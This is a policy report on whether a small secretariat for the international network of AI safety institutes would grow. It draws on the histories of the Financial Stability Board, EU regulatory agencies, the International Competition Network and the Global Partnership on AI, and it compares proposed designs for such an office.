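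In their account, international staff have authority because they apply general rules and know things that others don't. Both make the staff's decisions look neutral, so governments are less likely to treat them as political. For example, officials at the UN refugee agency help decide who counts as a refugee, which can determine whether someone is safe. The staff of an AI incident registry would have a milder form of this power, since they would decide which failures counted as incidents.

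Expertise can also widen a body's scope one reasonable step at a time. Barnett and Finnemore describe how the UN and the European Union began training police in countries outside the West. Professional police need courts, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so the training scheme became a plan to remake the justice system. Someone who writes guidance on testing models might similarly conclude that evaluators need training, then certification, and then inspection.

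Rules can become more important to staff than their purpose. Barnett and Finnemore call such behaviour pathological when it defeats the organisation's stated aims and comes from its own culture. UN officials have held elections in war-damaged countries because an election counted as success, even when evidence suggested it was too early. In the Asian financial crisis, the IMF prescribed much the same budget cuts and high interest rates as it had in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not overspent.

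Staff can also come to treat exceptions as normal. The refugee agency once insisted that refugees return home only voluntarily and safely, but its staff came to weigh this principle against other goals, such as building peace. Staff may also stop hearing criticism. A World Bank report on Lesotho described a country that historians and geographers would hardly have recognised, but whose problems the bank's staff knew how to solve. Finally, departments with different training may disagree, as the refugee agency's lawyers and regional offices did over returning refugees to risky conditions.

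These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because Barnett and Finnemore chose them as illustrations. They expect a milder form of the problem in any bureaucracy and a worse one where the mission is vague, feedback is weak, or one profession dominates. A secretariat for the institutes could easily meet all three conditions. Its mission might be as loose as the Network's "as appropriate" clauses, nobody can count the accidents that good testing prevents, and most of its staff would probably be evaluators. They might keep refining guidance for question-and-answer tests, which they know how to write, while companies sell agents that need different tests.

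Member governments are partly responsible for this freedom. *Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) explains that most large organisations have ambiguous mandates, which staff must turn into working procedures. Governments that are unable or unwilling to do the job themselves may even want staff to act independently. The IMF's founding articles barred it from interfering in national economies, but its economists' expertise gradually made more intervention seem logical to member governments.

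### Staff who design the next body

Some bodies have more autonomy because international officials helped write their rules. In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), Tana Johnson examined who had created a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations. Busby's review of the book, *Are states losing control to IOs?* (2015), reports that staff of existing organisations helped create between 55% and 80% of those founded since the 1950s.

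Bodies designed by international staff tend to have fewer of the controls that governments like, such as vetoes, frequent oversight meetings and a tight hold on funding. When the staff had little or no input from states, the chance that states would hold oversight meetings at least once a year was 46 percentage points lower. Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, writes that the pattern holds after allowing for the possibility that governments cared less about these bodies from the start.

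UNAIDS, which coordinates the UN's work on AIDS, is one example. Governments pushed for it against the wishes of several UN agencies, but officials, particularly at the World Health Organization, influenced its design. These officials gave AIDS activists a place on its board, which made it harder for governments to impose decisions.

States accept such help because they need people who know how to set up an organisation. Johnson and Urpelainen (2012), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, found that officials may get broad freedom over the design even when they openly disagree with governments. The institutes might face this if they asked the OECD or the UN to host a secretariat, since the host's lawyers and managers would probably draft its rules. Early choices also last. International institutions "change slowly and rarely die", as Johnson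 puts it in *An Abdication of Global Governance?*

Busby admires the research but rejects the conclusion that states are losing control. They can cut a body's funding, work through other organizations, or replace its leaders. In 2011 auditors found that recipients had diverted modest sums from the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Under American pressure, its board appointed a new general manager, and the executive director resigned. Johnson also expects staff to have less influence where security is at stake or where a capable group of states negotiates the design. Both conditions probably apply to AI testing, so governments would probably examine a new body's rules closely.

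### Tasks that members add

Members often cause the growth themselves. After a crisis, ministers want to show that they are acting, and the quickest way is to give an existing office another job, as happened when the Financial Action Task Force took on terrorist financing. If the Network had a secretariat and another AI agent broke into a government's computers, the secretariat would be an obvious place to put an alert desk.

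Quiet periods can also encourage growth. Former senior IMF officials told Liu that without a crisis the fund's leaders "need to look for other things to do", which led them to take on climate and health. Liu interviewed 14 people who had worked at 11 organisations and concluded that senior staff usually start such expansions, hoping to please the member whose support matters most.

The job advertisements fit this explanation. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, organisations without an AI mandate began to advertise AI work, but only where their main member state treated AI as a priority. Organisations dominated by the United States reduced their climate work after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Liu's analysis simplifies by assuming that each organisation has one main member, but the finding suggests that a secretariat is more likely to follow its main member than to escape its members'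 control. In the Network, smaller members might have more to fear from staff who try too hard to keep the United States interested than from staff who ignore all the members.

### What holds growth back

Annual budgets are the most direct restraint on growth, because staff have to justify their posts every year. Governments also limit staff by earmarking money for particular projects, which Johnson describes as a way to regain control. But a secretariat without secure funding from its members has to look for money elsewhere, and its donors may end up setting its priorities. In 2015 the World Health Organization got almost 80% of its income from external sources, according to Heldt and Schmidtke, who give the Gates Foundation as an example. For an AI secretariat, the most willing donors could be the companies whose models its members test.

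Seconded staff, whom members lend for a few years, have less reason to enlarge the secretariat because their careers are at their home institutes. But they take their knowledge with them when they leave, and rich institutes can lend more people than poor ones. Secondment may therefore protect members from an expanding secretariat while giving the largest members more influence.

Consensus rules slow a secretariat's growth but also make it hard to reverse, because any member can block ending an old task as well as starting a new one. Giving each task an end date would solve this problem, because extending the task would then require everyone's agreement.

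Rival bodies limit a secretariat's growth too, because governments can go elsewhere, but competition can also encourage growth. Staff who fear that the G7, the OECD or a UN office will make them irrelevant have a reason to take on fashionable subjects first.

### The environmental secretariats

*Managers of Global Change* (2009), a comparative study edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, is the closest thing to a test of whether a bureaucracy's size increases its influence. It covers nine international environmental bureaucracies. Four serve treaties on ozone, climate, biodiversity and desertification. The others are the UN Environment Programme, the secretariats of the International Maritime Organization and the Global Environment Facility (a fund for projects in poorer countries), and the parts of the World Bank and the OECD that work on the environment.

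*Studying the influence of international bureaucracies* (Biermann, Siebenhüner and colleagues, 2009) examines three types of influence. Staff could change what people knew or believed about a problem, shape negotiations and rules, or help countries put agreements into practice. The study uses three groups of factors to explain differences in influence: the nature of the problem, the body's formal position and resources, and its people and procedures.

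Judging influence this way takes a good deal of interpretation. If governments tighten a treaty after reading a secretariat's paper, the paper may have persuaded them, or the secretariat may have guessed what they already wanted. Ege et al. (2022) note that later researchers have also struggled to show that formal autonomy leads to influence over actual decisions.

The study found that the tiny ozone secretariat had considerable influence, while the much larger climate secretariat had the least room to act of all nine. The chapter on the climate secretariat describes it as living "in a straitjacket". Its main job was to organise the annual conferences where governments negotiated, and governments guarded the agenda closely. Cutting greenhouse gases affects almost every industry, and the United States and China opposed strong international action for much of the 2000s, as Busby points out.

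The ozone staff had an easier problem. Relatively few companies made the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes. Once governments had broadly agreed on what to do, they could let experienced officials prepare papers and suggest compromises without much fear of the result. The ozone staff also earned a reputation for being knowledgeable and impartial, which probably helped, but nine cases are too few to separate the effect of the staff's quality from the effect of the easier problem.

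The climate secretariat gained more freedom later. After the disappointing Copenhagen conference of 2009, its staff began to work with cities, companies and campaign groups as well as governments, and governments let them. The secretariat now has around 500 employees. It gained this freedom because governments became willing to tolerate a wider role, since growth alone had not loosened the constraints on it during the period that the study covered.

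A secretariat that worked on test methods would be in a position more like the ozone staff's, and could have real influence with only a few employees. If members asked it to help arrange a slowdown, they would probably watch it as closely as governments watched the climate secretariat, even if it were small.

### Is growth a failure?

A secretariat may grow because its staff have captured it and now run it partly for themselves, or because members liked its work and asked for more. Staff numbers alone can't show which explanation is right, but other records could.

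| Evidence | If staff drove the growth | If members wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal for a new task | Comes from the secretariat | Comes from members, often after a crisis |
| Staff compared with work done | Staff numbers rise faster than the number of tests, alerts or reports | Both rise together |
| Extra funding | Members resist it, or the money comes from outside | Several members pay more than they have to |
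| Use of the results | Few institutes use them | Institutes rely on them and ask for more |
| End of a task | The posts remain | The posts go too |

None of these signs is conclusive. A government may quietly ask the secretariat to propose something it does not want to propose itself. Extra administrators may look like waste when they were hired because members demanded more audits and reports. The income figures collected by Heldt and Schmidtke slightly favour the view that members wanted growth, since the organisations that grew richest were those with many tasks or with financial tasks, not those with the freest rules for raising money.

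Growth driven by staff can still benefit the public. Johnson argues that governments look after their own citizens, while international officials often care about solving the problem, so some competition between them is healthy. Members who pay for the office may be less keen on its growth, and people who dislike its decisions can't vote its staff out.

In its climate work, the IMF's staff tried to follow their largest member, the United States, but went further than it wanted. The initiative seems to have come from senior staff, who chose a subject that the Biden administration cared about. But in 2023 a senior Treasury official in that administration said that the fund should not try to be an expert on climate, and in 2025 Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out its main job.

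## What became of coordination bodies that began small?

Five of the six organisations in Heldt and Schmidtke's figures started with a treaty and at least 70 staff. The institutes' Network has neither, so bodies that began as committees with borrowed staff are a better guide to its future. Four useful examples are a forum of financial authorities, the European Union's networks of regulators, a network of competition authorities, and the Global Partnership on AI. Only some of the European regulators ended up with an agency that can give binding orders.

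### From the Financial Stability Forum to the Financial Stability Board

In October 1998, after the Asian financial crisis had spread to Russia, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank, how financial authorities could work together better. In *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, Tietmeyer (1999) reported that banking, securities and insurance supervisors each had their own international committee, and that none could assess risks to the whole system. But he thought "sweeping institutional changes are not needed".

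The report proposed a Financial Stability Forum that would meet about twice a year, with three seats for each G7 country and 14 for international bodies. Its secretariat would be based at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel bank that serves central banks, and would borrow staff from the BIS, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. IMF and World Bank staff could stay in Washington. G7 ministers agreed the same month, and the Forum first met in April 1999.

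The Forum did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. That November the G20 leaders called for it to admit more countries, and in April 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) replaced it. The leaders later asked for a more lasting basis for the board, and in 2012 they agreed on what the FSB (2020) calls a "gradual approach". In January 2013 the board became an association under Swiss law, which gave it legal personality without a treaty that parliaments would have to ratify.

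| | Forum, as proposed in 1999 | Board in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National members | The G7 countries | 25 jurisdictions, including Russia, whose officials currently stay away |
| Founding text | A report that G7 ministers endorsed | A charter that G20 leaders endorsed |
| Legal form | None | Swiss association |
| Staff | "A small secretariat" | 38 on average |
| Host | BIS | BIS |
| Legal force of its decisions | None | None |

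The trade site Finadium reports that the FSB cost 12.3 million Swiss francs in its first 14 months as an association, or about 10.5 million a year. In the year to March 2026 it cost 15.2 million (FSB, 2026), an increase of about 45% in twelve years, or roughly 3% a year. More than a tenth of the latest figure went on refunding American staff for US income tax on salaries that Switzerland does not tax. The secretariat had 35 staff in 2020–21 and 40 in 2024–25, and has since shrunk slightly. The accounts leave out office space, computers and administration, which the BIS provides free. The FSB coordinates financial regulation for most of the world's large economies at a reported cost of roughly a fifth of the British AI institute's budget.

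Its funding helps explain why it stayed small. The BIS pays 98% of the recorded costs under a five-year budget framework, and the board sends it a budget proposal every year. The present agreement runs until January 2028 and then renews automatically unless either side gives at least a year's notice. Anyone who wanted a much larger secretariat would therefore have to convince the BIS as well as the members. The secretariat also recruits mainly from the members' authorities, and many of its staff, like secondees, presumably expect to return to them.

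The board's scope has changed more than its size, so headcount understates its growth. Tietmeyer wanted a forum that would spot weaknesses and share information. The board now also writes standards on subjects that no other body covers, monitors whether members apply them, and runs six regional groups that reach 70 more jurisdictions. It founded a separate Swiss foundation, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, to promote a worldwide system of identity codes for companies that trade in financial markets. The board can still appoint or remove the foundation's directors at any time, although it does not normally intend to. If the secretariat had run the codes itself, it would appear to have grown much faster.

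The FSB has gained little autonomy. Its members take all decisions by consensus, including those on the work programme, the budget and who leads the staff. They also control implementation at home. In 2014 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that members had not fully carried out most of the G20's financial reforms. In March 2026 the FSB was still reviewing why progress had slowed. This history may reassure governments that worry about runaway secretariats, but 13 years of legal personality have not made members keep their promises.

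### Why Europe's financial supervisors got agencies

The EU's securities supervisors set up a joint committee in 2001, and its banking supervisors got one in 2004. Each committee had a small secretariat, advised the European Commission, and wrote guidelines that national supervisors could ignore. In 2008, several banks that operated in more than one country failed or nearly failed, and national authorities mostly protected their own depositors and taxpayers. The Dutch and Belgian governments, for example, split the bank Fortis along their border.

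An expert group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, reported in February 2009 that the committees had reached the limit of what they could do without legal powers. EU legislators agreed, and on 1 January 2011 three agencies replaced the committees for securities, banking and insurance.

The agencies draft technical rules, which the Commission can turn into binding law. They can settle some disputes between national supervisors, and in a declared emergency they can order those supervisors to act. The securities agency also supervises credit rating agencies directly. Britain challenged the securities agency's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in court and lost in 2014. The securities and banking agencies now employ more than 200 people each, several times as many as the old committees did.

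Members kept some control. The heads of the national authorities sit on each agency's main board and vote on its rules, so the old committee continues as part of the new agency. The political scientist David Levi-Faur wrote about this blending of networks and agencies in 2011. Mark Thatcher and David Coen had argued in 2008 that European regulation evolves in steps, each building on the last. Both ideas fit the financial supervisors well. But a theory of gradual steps doesn't explain why another group of European regulators stopped halfway to becoming an agency, even though it had a similar network and the Commission was eager to replace it.

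### Why Europe's telecoms regulators kept a board

The European Commission created a group of national telecoms regulators in 2002, and in 2007 it proposed a European authority to take over the group's work. National regulators objected, and most governments and the European Parliament also thought the plan gave Brussels too much power. The compromise, reached in 2009, was the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), a board of national regulators without legal personality. National regulators must take its guidelines seriously, but it can't overrule them. A separate agency, the BEREC Office, supports the board. In 2016 the Commission proposed merging the two into one full agency, but in 2018 legislators kept them separate.

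The difference probably comes more from the two industries than from the regulators' lobbying skill. A failing bank can bring down banks abroad within days, whereas a bad decision about telephone prices in Portugal hardly affects customers in Sweden. Telecoms regulators never faced a crisis that made their network look inadequate. The most visible cross-border problem, the high cost of using a mobile phone abroad, did not need an agency either, because the EU capped those charges by law from 2007. National regulators could therefore argue that an agency would take away their powers without solving an urgent problem.

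AI safety is closer to banking in this respect, since a model with weak safeguards can do damage in any country where people can use it. But the financial supervisors needed more than a crisis to get agencies. The EU also had a parliament and a council of ministers that could pass a law binding every member, including those that were outvoted, and a court that could hear Britain's complaint. The G20 faced the same crisis but had no such lawmaking bodies or court, so it created a board that decides by consensus.

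The telecoms office is an example of a small secretariat that governments turned into a separate legal body. Its founders expected it to succeed the old group's secretariat and work from Brussels, according to the BEREC Office (2025). In 2010, however, governments gave it a seat in Riga. It started with 16 posts and 12 external staff, which made it the smallest regulatory agency in the EU.

An EU agency has much the same paperwork whether it has 28 staff or 800. At the BEREC Office, an accounting officer signs the annual accounts, a management board assesses the annual report, and a planning document sets out staff and money for several years ahead. The European Court of Auditors also reports on the accounts every year, as in its *Report on the annual accounts of the Office* (2015). The Commission must evaluate the office's performance, tasks and location, and published its latest evaluation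 in January 2026. The office has needed staff to handle its own administration, and an observer who judged it by headcount might blame them for growth that the rules required. By contrast, the Financial Stability Board has its own legal personality but leaves its payroll and offices to the BIS.

### A competition network with a borrowed secretariat

In the 1990s the European Commission wanted the World Trade Organization to adopt rules on competition policy, which deals with cartels, monopolies and mergers. The United States was wary of binding rules. An advisory committee to the US government suggested a looser initiative instead, and European officials came round to the idea in September 2000. More than 40 officials and lawyers discussed it at Ditchley Park in England in February 2001. On 25 October 2001 senior officials from 14 jurisdictions launched the International Competition Network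 (ICN), according to the ICN. Trade ministers gave up on competition rules at the World Trade Organization in 2004, but the network continued.

The ICN has no treaty, no headquarters and no permanent secretariat. An enthusiastic column in Competition Policy International (2021) attributes this to "both foresight and necessity" and argues that members deal with one another more directly and more often than in forums that rely on a permanent staff. That may be true, but people who have put years into a network are likely to think well of how it works.

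The ICN, which began with 14 members, now has more than 135, according to Canada's Competition Bureau. That growth raised the number of possible pairs of members from 91 to 9,045, but the network has stayed manageable without a central office because most pairs never need to talk. Members join working groups on subjects such as mergers, cartels and running an agency, and a few agencies lead each group. The number of pairs is a guide to the work of coordination when every member must deal with every other, and the AI safety institutes' joint tests have needed that only among a few members at a time.

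The ICN mainly produces recommended practices, manuals and workshops. Early on, it advised countries not to require paperwork for mergers with hardly any connection to their own markets, and several changed their laws to match. In 2019 it adopted a framework on fair procedure, under which agencies make promises that include transparency towards the companies they investigate. The US Justice Department had proposed a separate international agreement on the subject a year earlier, but members found it easier to use the existing network. Agencies sign up to the framework individually, and the Competition Bureau's *International community creates new framework for fair and effective competition law enforcement* (2019) announced that the ICN would report to its members on how agencies were applying it.

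The effect of these products is harder to judge. The ICN (2025) describes a year of workshops, webinars and a report on competition in food markets, which shows activity more than effect. The work also falls mostly within what Verdier considers the easy part of cooperation. The ICN has no procedure for dealing with a government that protects its national champion, and has never claimed to have one.

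Members support the network by doing its work. Canada's Competition Bureau served as the secretariat for years alongside its regular duties. In 2024–25 the Italian competition authority took over as the "anchor agency" of a team from several agencies. Agencies in Taiwan and Brazil hosted workshops that year, economists from member agencies met in Budapest, and the French authority ran a meeting online. A minority of members also take on the chair's office, the annual conference and the working groups. The network has more than 135 members and a few dozen such jobs, so the typical member probably contributes little beyond the time its officials spend on calls.

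Unpaid "non-governmental advisers", including lawyers, economists and academics, also do some of the ICN's work. Many of the lawyers represent companies that its member agencies investigate. An AI network that saved money this way would find plenty of volunteers among developers and the firms that advise them, and would have to decide how much drafting to leave to them.

The change of secretariat in 2025 is evidence that a network can move its office from one government to another without closing. A rotating office has little chance to develop interests of its own, since its staff work for whichever agency hosts it. But a member has to volunteer each time, and the new team has to learn what the old one knew. The ICN's move to a team of several agencies suggests the job had become large enough for members to want to share it.

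### Why the Global Partnership on AI moved into the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is the closest precedent in subject matter. The United States refused to join until May 2020, a month before the launch, partly because American officials feared the new body would hinder innovation.

The founders tried to avoid a single large office. The OECD in Paris housed a small secretariat, while expert groups did the substantive work on subjects such as data governance and the future of jobs. Support centres in Montreal and Paris helped them, and a third centre opened in Tokyo in 2024. The governments that hosted the centres largely paid for them. Governments had more reason to fund the projects that interested them than to fund the whole organisation.

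Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) concludes that the partnership had trouble with its structure and lacked stable funding and a clear mission. Its experts could produce a good report that no ministry had asked for. Even a light design can be a burden when three centres, a secretariat, expert groups and a ministers' council all have to agree on who does what.

GPAI also competed with the OECD, which shared its building. The OECD already had its AI principles, and in 2020 it opened an online observatory of AI policy. It had permanent staff, a regular budget and most of the same member governments. On 3 July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, the two announced that they would combine their work. The new partnership began with 44 countries, according to the OECD (2024). The OECD had 38 members, so GPAI added only six countries. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat*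 (2024) proposes keeping the GPAI brand, putting all members on an equal footing, and cutting costs and duplication.

Governments thus ended GPAI's four years as a lightweight body by handing its work to the OECD, an established bureaucracy. GPAI's secretariat never became large, but the OECD's remit on AI grew. The merger may still have benefited members. Brookings expected it to give them more say and a steadier budget, which suggests that governments had found the lightweight version hard to steer.

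The institutes' Network is less at risk of the same fate. Its members' own evaluators do the work, so it needs no common research budget, and its joint tests have a clear purpose. But other bodies, such as the G7, are starting to work on the same subject, and the OECD could host the Network as easily as it did GPAI.

### How often international organisations die

Many intergovernmental organisations have ceased to exist, contrary to Johnson's remark that international institutions "rarely die", a common view among scholars. States founded 561 such organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average. Of all 561, 47 (about one in twelve) ended within ten years, and just under a fifth ended within twenty.

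A body that ends has not always failed. Of the 218 that ended, members dissolved 58 outright, let 48 lapse into inactivity, replaced 61 with a successor and merged 40 into another organisation. In nearly half of the cases, then, another body took over at least some of the work. If the sample had included informal bodies, the Financial Stability Forum would count as having ended, although its host, some of its people and much of its work carried on under a new name.

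Technical and scientific organisations were less likely to die than economic ones, and when they did die they were more likely to have a successor. This is mildly encouraging for a body that sets test methods. Security organisations did worst, and AI testing is moving towards security, as the renaming of Britain's institute suggests. Organisations with many members also lasted longer than small ones, but this may be because successful organisations attract members.

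Many of the organisations that ended did so because of war and other upheavals. About a quarter of those that existed during the 1930s ended in that decade, and the share was higher in the 1940s. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which uses data from 1815 to 2016, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause. Major organisations are much less likely to end. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 that have ended since 1815, so anyone who judges by the United Nations or the World Bank will overestimate how long a new secretariat would last.

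The Network's members might fear a member's departure more than any other shock, given the American position on AI governance. Yet von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that only some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end. When the dominant state in a region leaves, the remaining members may reform the organisation, and the state may come back. This offers limited reassurance, because the United States dominates AI more than most regional powers dominate their neighbours, since it also has most of the systems that the institutes test.

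### Organisations that go on without achieving much

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations that promote trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013. About 52% were alive and working, nearly 38% were "zombies" that held meetings but made no progress, and around 10% were dead.

The test had two steps. Gray first checked a yearbook of international organisations to see whether a body was still active. If it was not, it counted as dead. For the active ones, Gray estimated how much members would be expected to trade with one another, using the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they shared a border, a language or a colonial past. An organisation whose members traded less than this estimate counted as a zombie:

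actual trade − expected trade < 0

This is a sensible but imperfect measure of progress for a trade body. Two members may trade little because they are quarrelling, which no secretariat can prevent, and officials may benefit from meeting even when trade does not grow. Gray acknowledges that some zombies may be useful in this way. Others succeed at a different job, such as the Economic Community of West African States, which did little for trade but became an effective organiser of peacekeeping.

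Gray's explanation is a problem for governments that want the weakest possible secretariat. Organisations were more likely to stay alive if they could attract good staff and if those staff could carry out policy without constant political control. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to recognise the Guyanese prime minister who had helped to found it. Guyana was then fairly prosperous for the region, but as it became poorer and Georgetown more violent, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. A 2012 report found that younger staff stayed just long enough to improve their CVs.

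The evidence is a correlation among trade bodies, many in poorer regions, and it may arise because governments give more freedom to organisations they already expect to succeed. Gray also points out that members can manage simple coordination without a bureaucracy, as the ICN does. Still, the point about staff probably applies to AI safety too. People who can evaluate advanced AI systems have well-paid alternatives in companies and national institutes, and few of them would move abroad to do clerical work. A weak secretariat might therefore fail by publishing guidance nobody uses, long before it became powerful enough to worry anyone.

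### The bodies that left no record

Studies of decline miss many of the bodies most like a secretariat for the institutes. The count of 561 covers only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, regular meetings and a budget. Gray's sample includes only organisations that had a secretariat, staff and an annual budget at some point. The institutes' Network has never had a secretariat, so if it ended next year, it would not count as a death in either study.

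Comparisons that look only at surviving organizations are even more misleading. Suppose 20 secretariats each start with five staff. After ten years, eight have closed, eight still have five staff, and four have grown to 50.

| Which secretariats are counted | Average staff after ten years | Growth since the start |
|---|---|---|
| The four that grew | 50 | Tenfold |
| The 12 that survive | 20 | Fourfold |
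| All 20, with closed ones at zero | 12 | 2.4 times |

The typical small secretariat either closed or stayed the same size. One in five grew, or one in three of those that survived. Someone who knows only the four famous ones will get the mistaken impression that small secretariats usually turn into bureaucracies.

The four bodies described in this section are a biased sample. They are well known because they lasted, or in GPAI's case because so many governments took part, and people who give examples of growth tend to choose the Financial Action Task Force, whose staff grew from a handful to several dozen. Nobody has compiled a list of all the informal networks that officials have founded, with the size of each one's secretariat and the date it stopped. Without such a list, it is unknown what share of small secretariats grow large and what share disappear without anyone outside noticing.

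## What forms could a secretariat for the institutes take?

Think tanks published several designs for a secretariat shortly before the institutes' Network first met in November 2024, when its members had settled almost nothing about its structure. Nobody knows how often small secretariats grow into large ones, so the members would have to judge any design by its rules and incentives.

*Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, compares a secretariat that rotates among members, one that stays in a single country, and one inside an intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD or the UN. It lists eleven jobs for the secretariat, including organising meetings, standardising evaluations, raising money and representing the Network abroad. Two or three people could organise the meetings but could not do all eleven jobs, so the proposal implies that the office would grow.

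Adan and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, preferred a small permanent core with other seats that rotate. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends that members who contribute more have more say, but it doesn't design a secretariat. These proposals discuss money only briefly and growth hardly at all, so several entries below are inferences from how each design would work.

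| Design | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | If a leading government changes course | Resistance to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office rotates among members | The current host | The current host | The others wait for the next term | Strong for staff, weak for scope |
| Office stays in one country | Mostly the host | Mostly the host's officials | The office may lose its money, its staff or its freedom to publish | Depends on the host's budget |
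| Office inside the OECD or UN | All members, perhaps in proportion to GDP | Members, with the organisation's managers | The office loses income but continues | Weak |
| Permanent core with rotating seats | Members, voluntarily at first | The permanent members more than the rest | A permanent seat falls empty or becomes an obstacle | Fairly strong at first |
| Leadership by contribution | Whoever wants influence | The largest contributors | The next largest contributor takes over | Weak if members compete to contribute |

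### An office that moves, stays put or joins the OECD

A rotating secretariat, which the G7 uses, gives every member a turn at setting the agenda and no host much time to build up a staff, but it loses institutional memory at each handover. If ten members each served for a year, each would host once a decade, and nearly every new host would have to learn the job from scratch. The AI summits have a similar problem. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat limit the summits' long-term effect on policy. A small institute might also have to decline its turn. A rotating office could take on more and more subjects without hiring anyone, if each host added a favourite topic and the next host kept it.

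A fixed office would retain more institutional knowledge, but it would depend on one government. A secretariat hosted by the US institute, which looked like a natural choice in 2024, would probably have shared the institute's later troubles. Britain, which now coordinates the Network, looks steadier, although its institute has narrowed its focus to security.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. That seems too harsh, since the US centre has stayed active in the Network's other work. The paper also points out that Britain's testing software, Inspect, is open source and would remain available if British policy changed. Members could protect other shared work by publishing what is safe to release and keeping copies of the rest in several countries.

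An office inside the OECD or the UN would not depend on one government. The host organisation could also provide legal immunity, a system for collecting contributions, and contact with countries that have no institute. *Safer together* lists the drawbacks as slow procedures, slower dealings with companies, and pressure to spend less time on the most advanced systems. Kenya and Singapore don't belong to the OECD, so they would need special terms there. A UN office would have to answer to countries outside the Network, including China. The Future Society advises the Network to work with the UN selectively, to protect its independence and technical focus. That seems a good reason not to put the secretariat there.

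A secretariat would be fairly cheap in any of these designs. The Financial Stability Board spends about 400,000 Swiss francs per employee (15.2 million francs for 38 people). At that rate, an office of ten would cost 4 million francs a year, or 400,000 for each of ten members. That would be a very small expense for Britain's institute. Australia's has only $29.9 million for four years, according to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, so its contribution might take a tenth of its budget. Contributions in proportion to GDP would be fairer to small institutes, but the United States would then owe the largest share, and its departure would leave the largest funding gap.

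### Core members, associates and observers

Adan and colleagues proposed that the office have permanent staff from the countries with the most developed institutes, which they took to be Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating staff from other members. They wanted it to help with technical cooperation without becoming "an independent power center". They noted that international secretariats have often grown, and thought that starting small would leave the Network free to build something larger later.

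Their three tiers of membership would decide who could use the office and instruct it:

- Core members, with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and see everything that members share. They would need strong cybersecurity.
- Associate members, whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety, would join working groups and see selected material, but could not vote.
- Observers, such as companies, universities and international organisations, would join particular projects.

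Tiers would let the Network grow without giving every new member a veto. But someone would have to decide which institutes qualify for each tier, and applying the criteria strictly in 2024 might have put some founding members in a lower one. Kenya and Australia, for example, had not yet said whether they would set up institutes. CSIS suggested a similar test for entry, requiring new members to show a minimum level of expertise.

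Companies would be the observers that need the most care to include. Adan and colleagues would invite them to groups on topics such as testing methods, where industry has much of the expertise, and keep them out of discussions of the Network's priorities. They also advised against letting companies share unreleased models with the whole Network, since members differ in their cybersecurity and their power over companies. Working groups with an end date would be a safe place to try out a new kind of participant, because an arrangement that went badly would end with the project.

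CSIS's rule that influence should follow contributions gives members a reason to invest. CSIS expected it to favour Britain and the United States. At the time, most of the institutes it had figures for had budgets of about $10 million a year, while Britain's had about $65 million. If the other nine members had each spent $10 million and votes had been proportional to budgets, Britain would have held 42% of the votes and the United States 6%, although most of the models that members want to test are American. With so little weight, the US centre might not stay in the Network for long.

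### Proposals since 2025

More recent proposals have said more about what countries should do together than about who would run the secretariat. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) asked the UN's yearly dialogue on AI to work towards a common framework for testing the most advanced models, with the UN's scientific panel helping to write it. In July the Atlantic Council commentary proposed regional networks that feed local experience into shared methods, with Africa's AI council as one example. That would spare each small country the cost of a separate institute, and a secretariat could deal with a few regional bodies instead of dozens of national ones.

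Other proposals followed the break-ins by AI agents in the summer. On 13 October about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would oversee standards for containing AI systems with hacking skills and keep a registry of serious incidents. The scientists also wanted developers to keep new models disconnected from outside networks at first. Komaitis would rather build expertise in many places, because governments now depend on companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies.

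On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a smaller option, a pilot scheme. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, a few willing countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to share, and then work out how to exchange the information securely. Businesses and governments that use AI could report incidents, as well as developers. The pilot would need perhaps a few staff and a secure mailbox. Unlike any of the 2024 designs, it would also give the members some evidence about the workload before they decided on a permanent office.

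### What it costs to keep an office small

Members could set up the office for a fixed term, such as three years, after which it would close unless they renewed it. An end date makes members discuss whether to keep the office, but it doesn't guarantee that the office stays small. The Financial Action Task Force's staff grew under limited mandates. Good evaluators may also not leave a secure job for one that could end in three years, and if renewal requires consensus, a single government can demand concessions each time.

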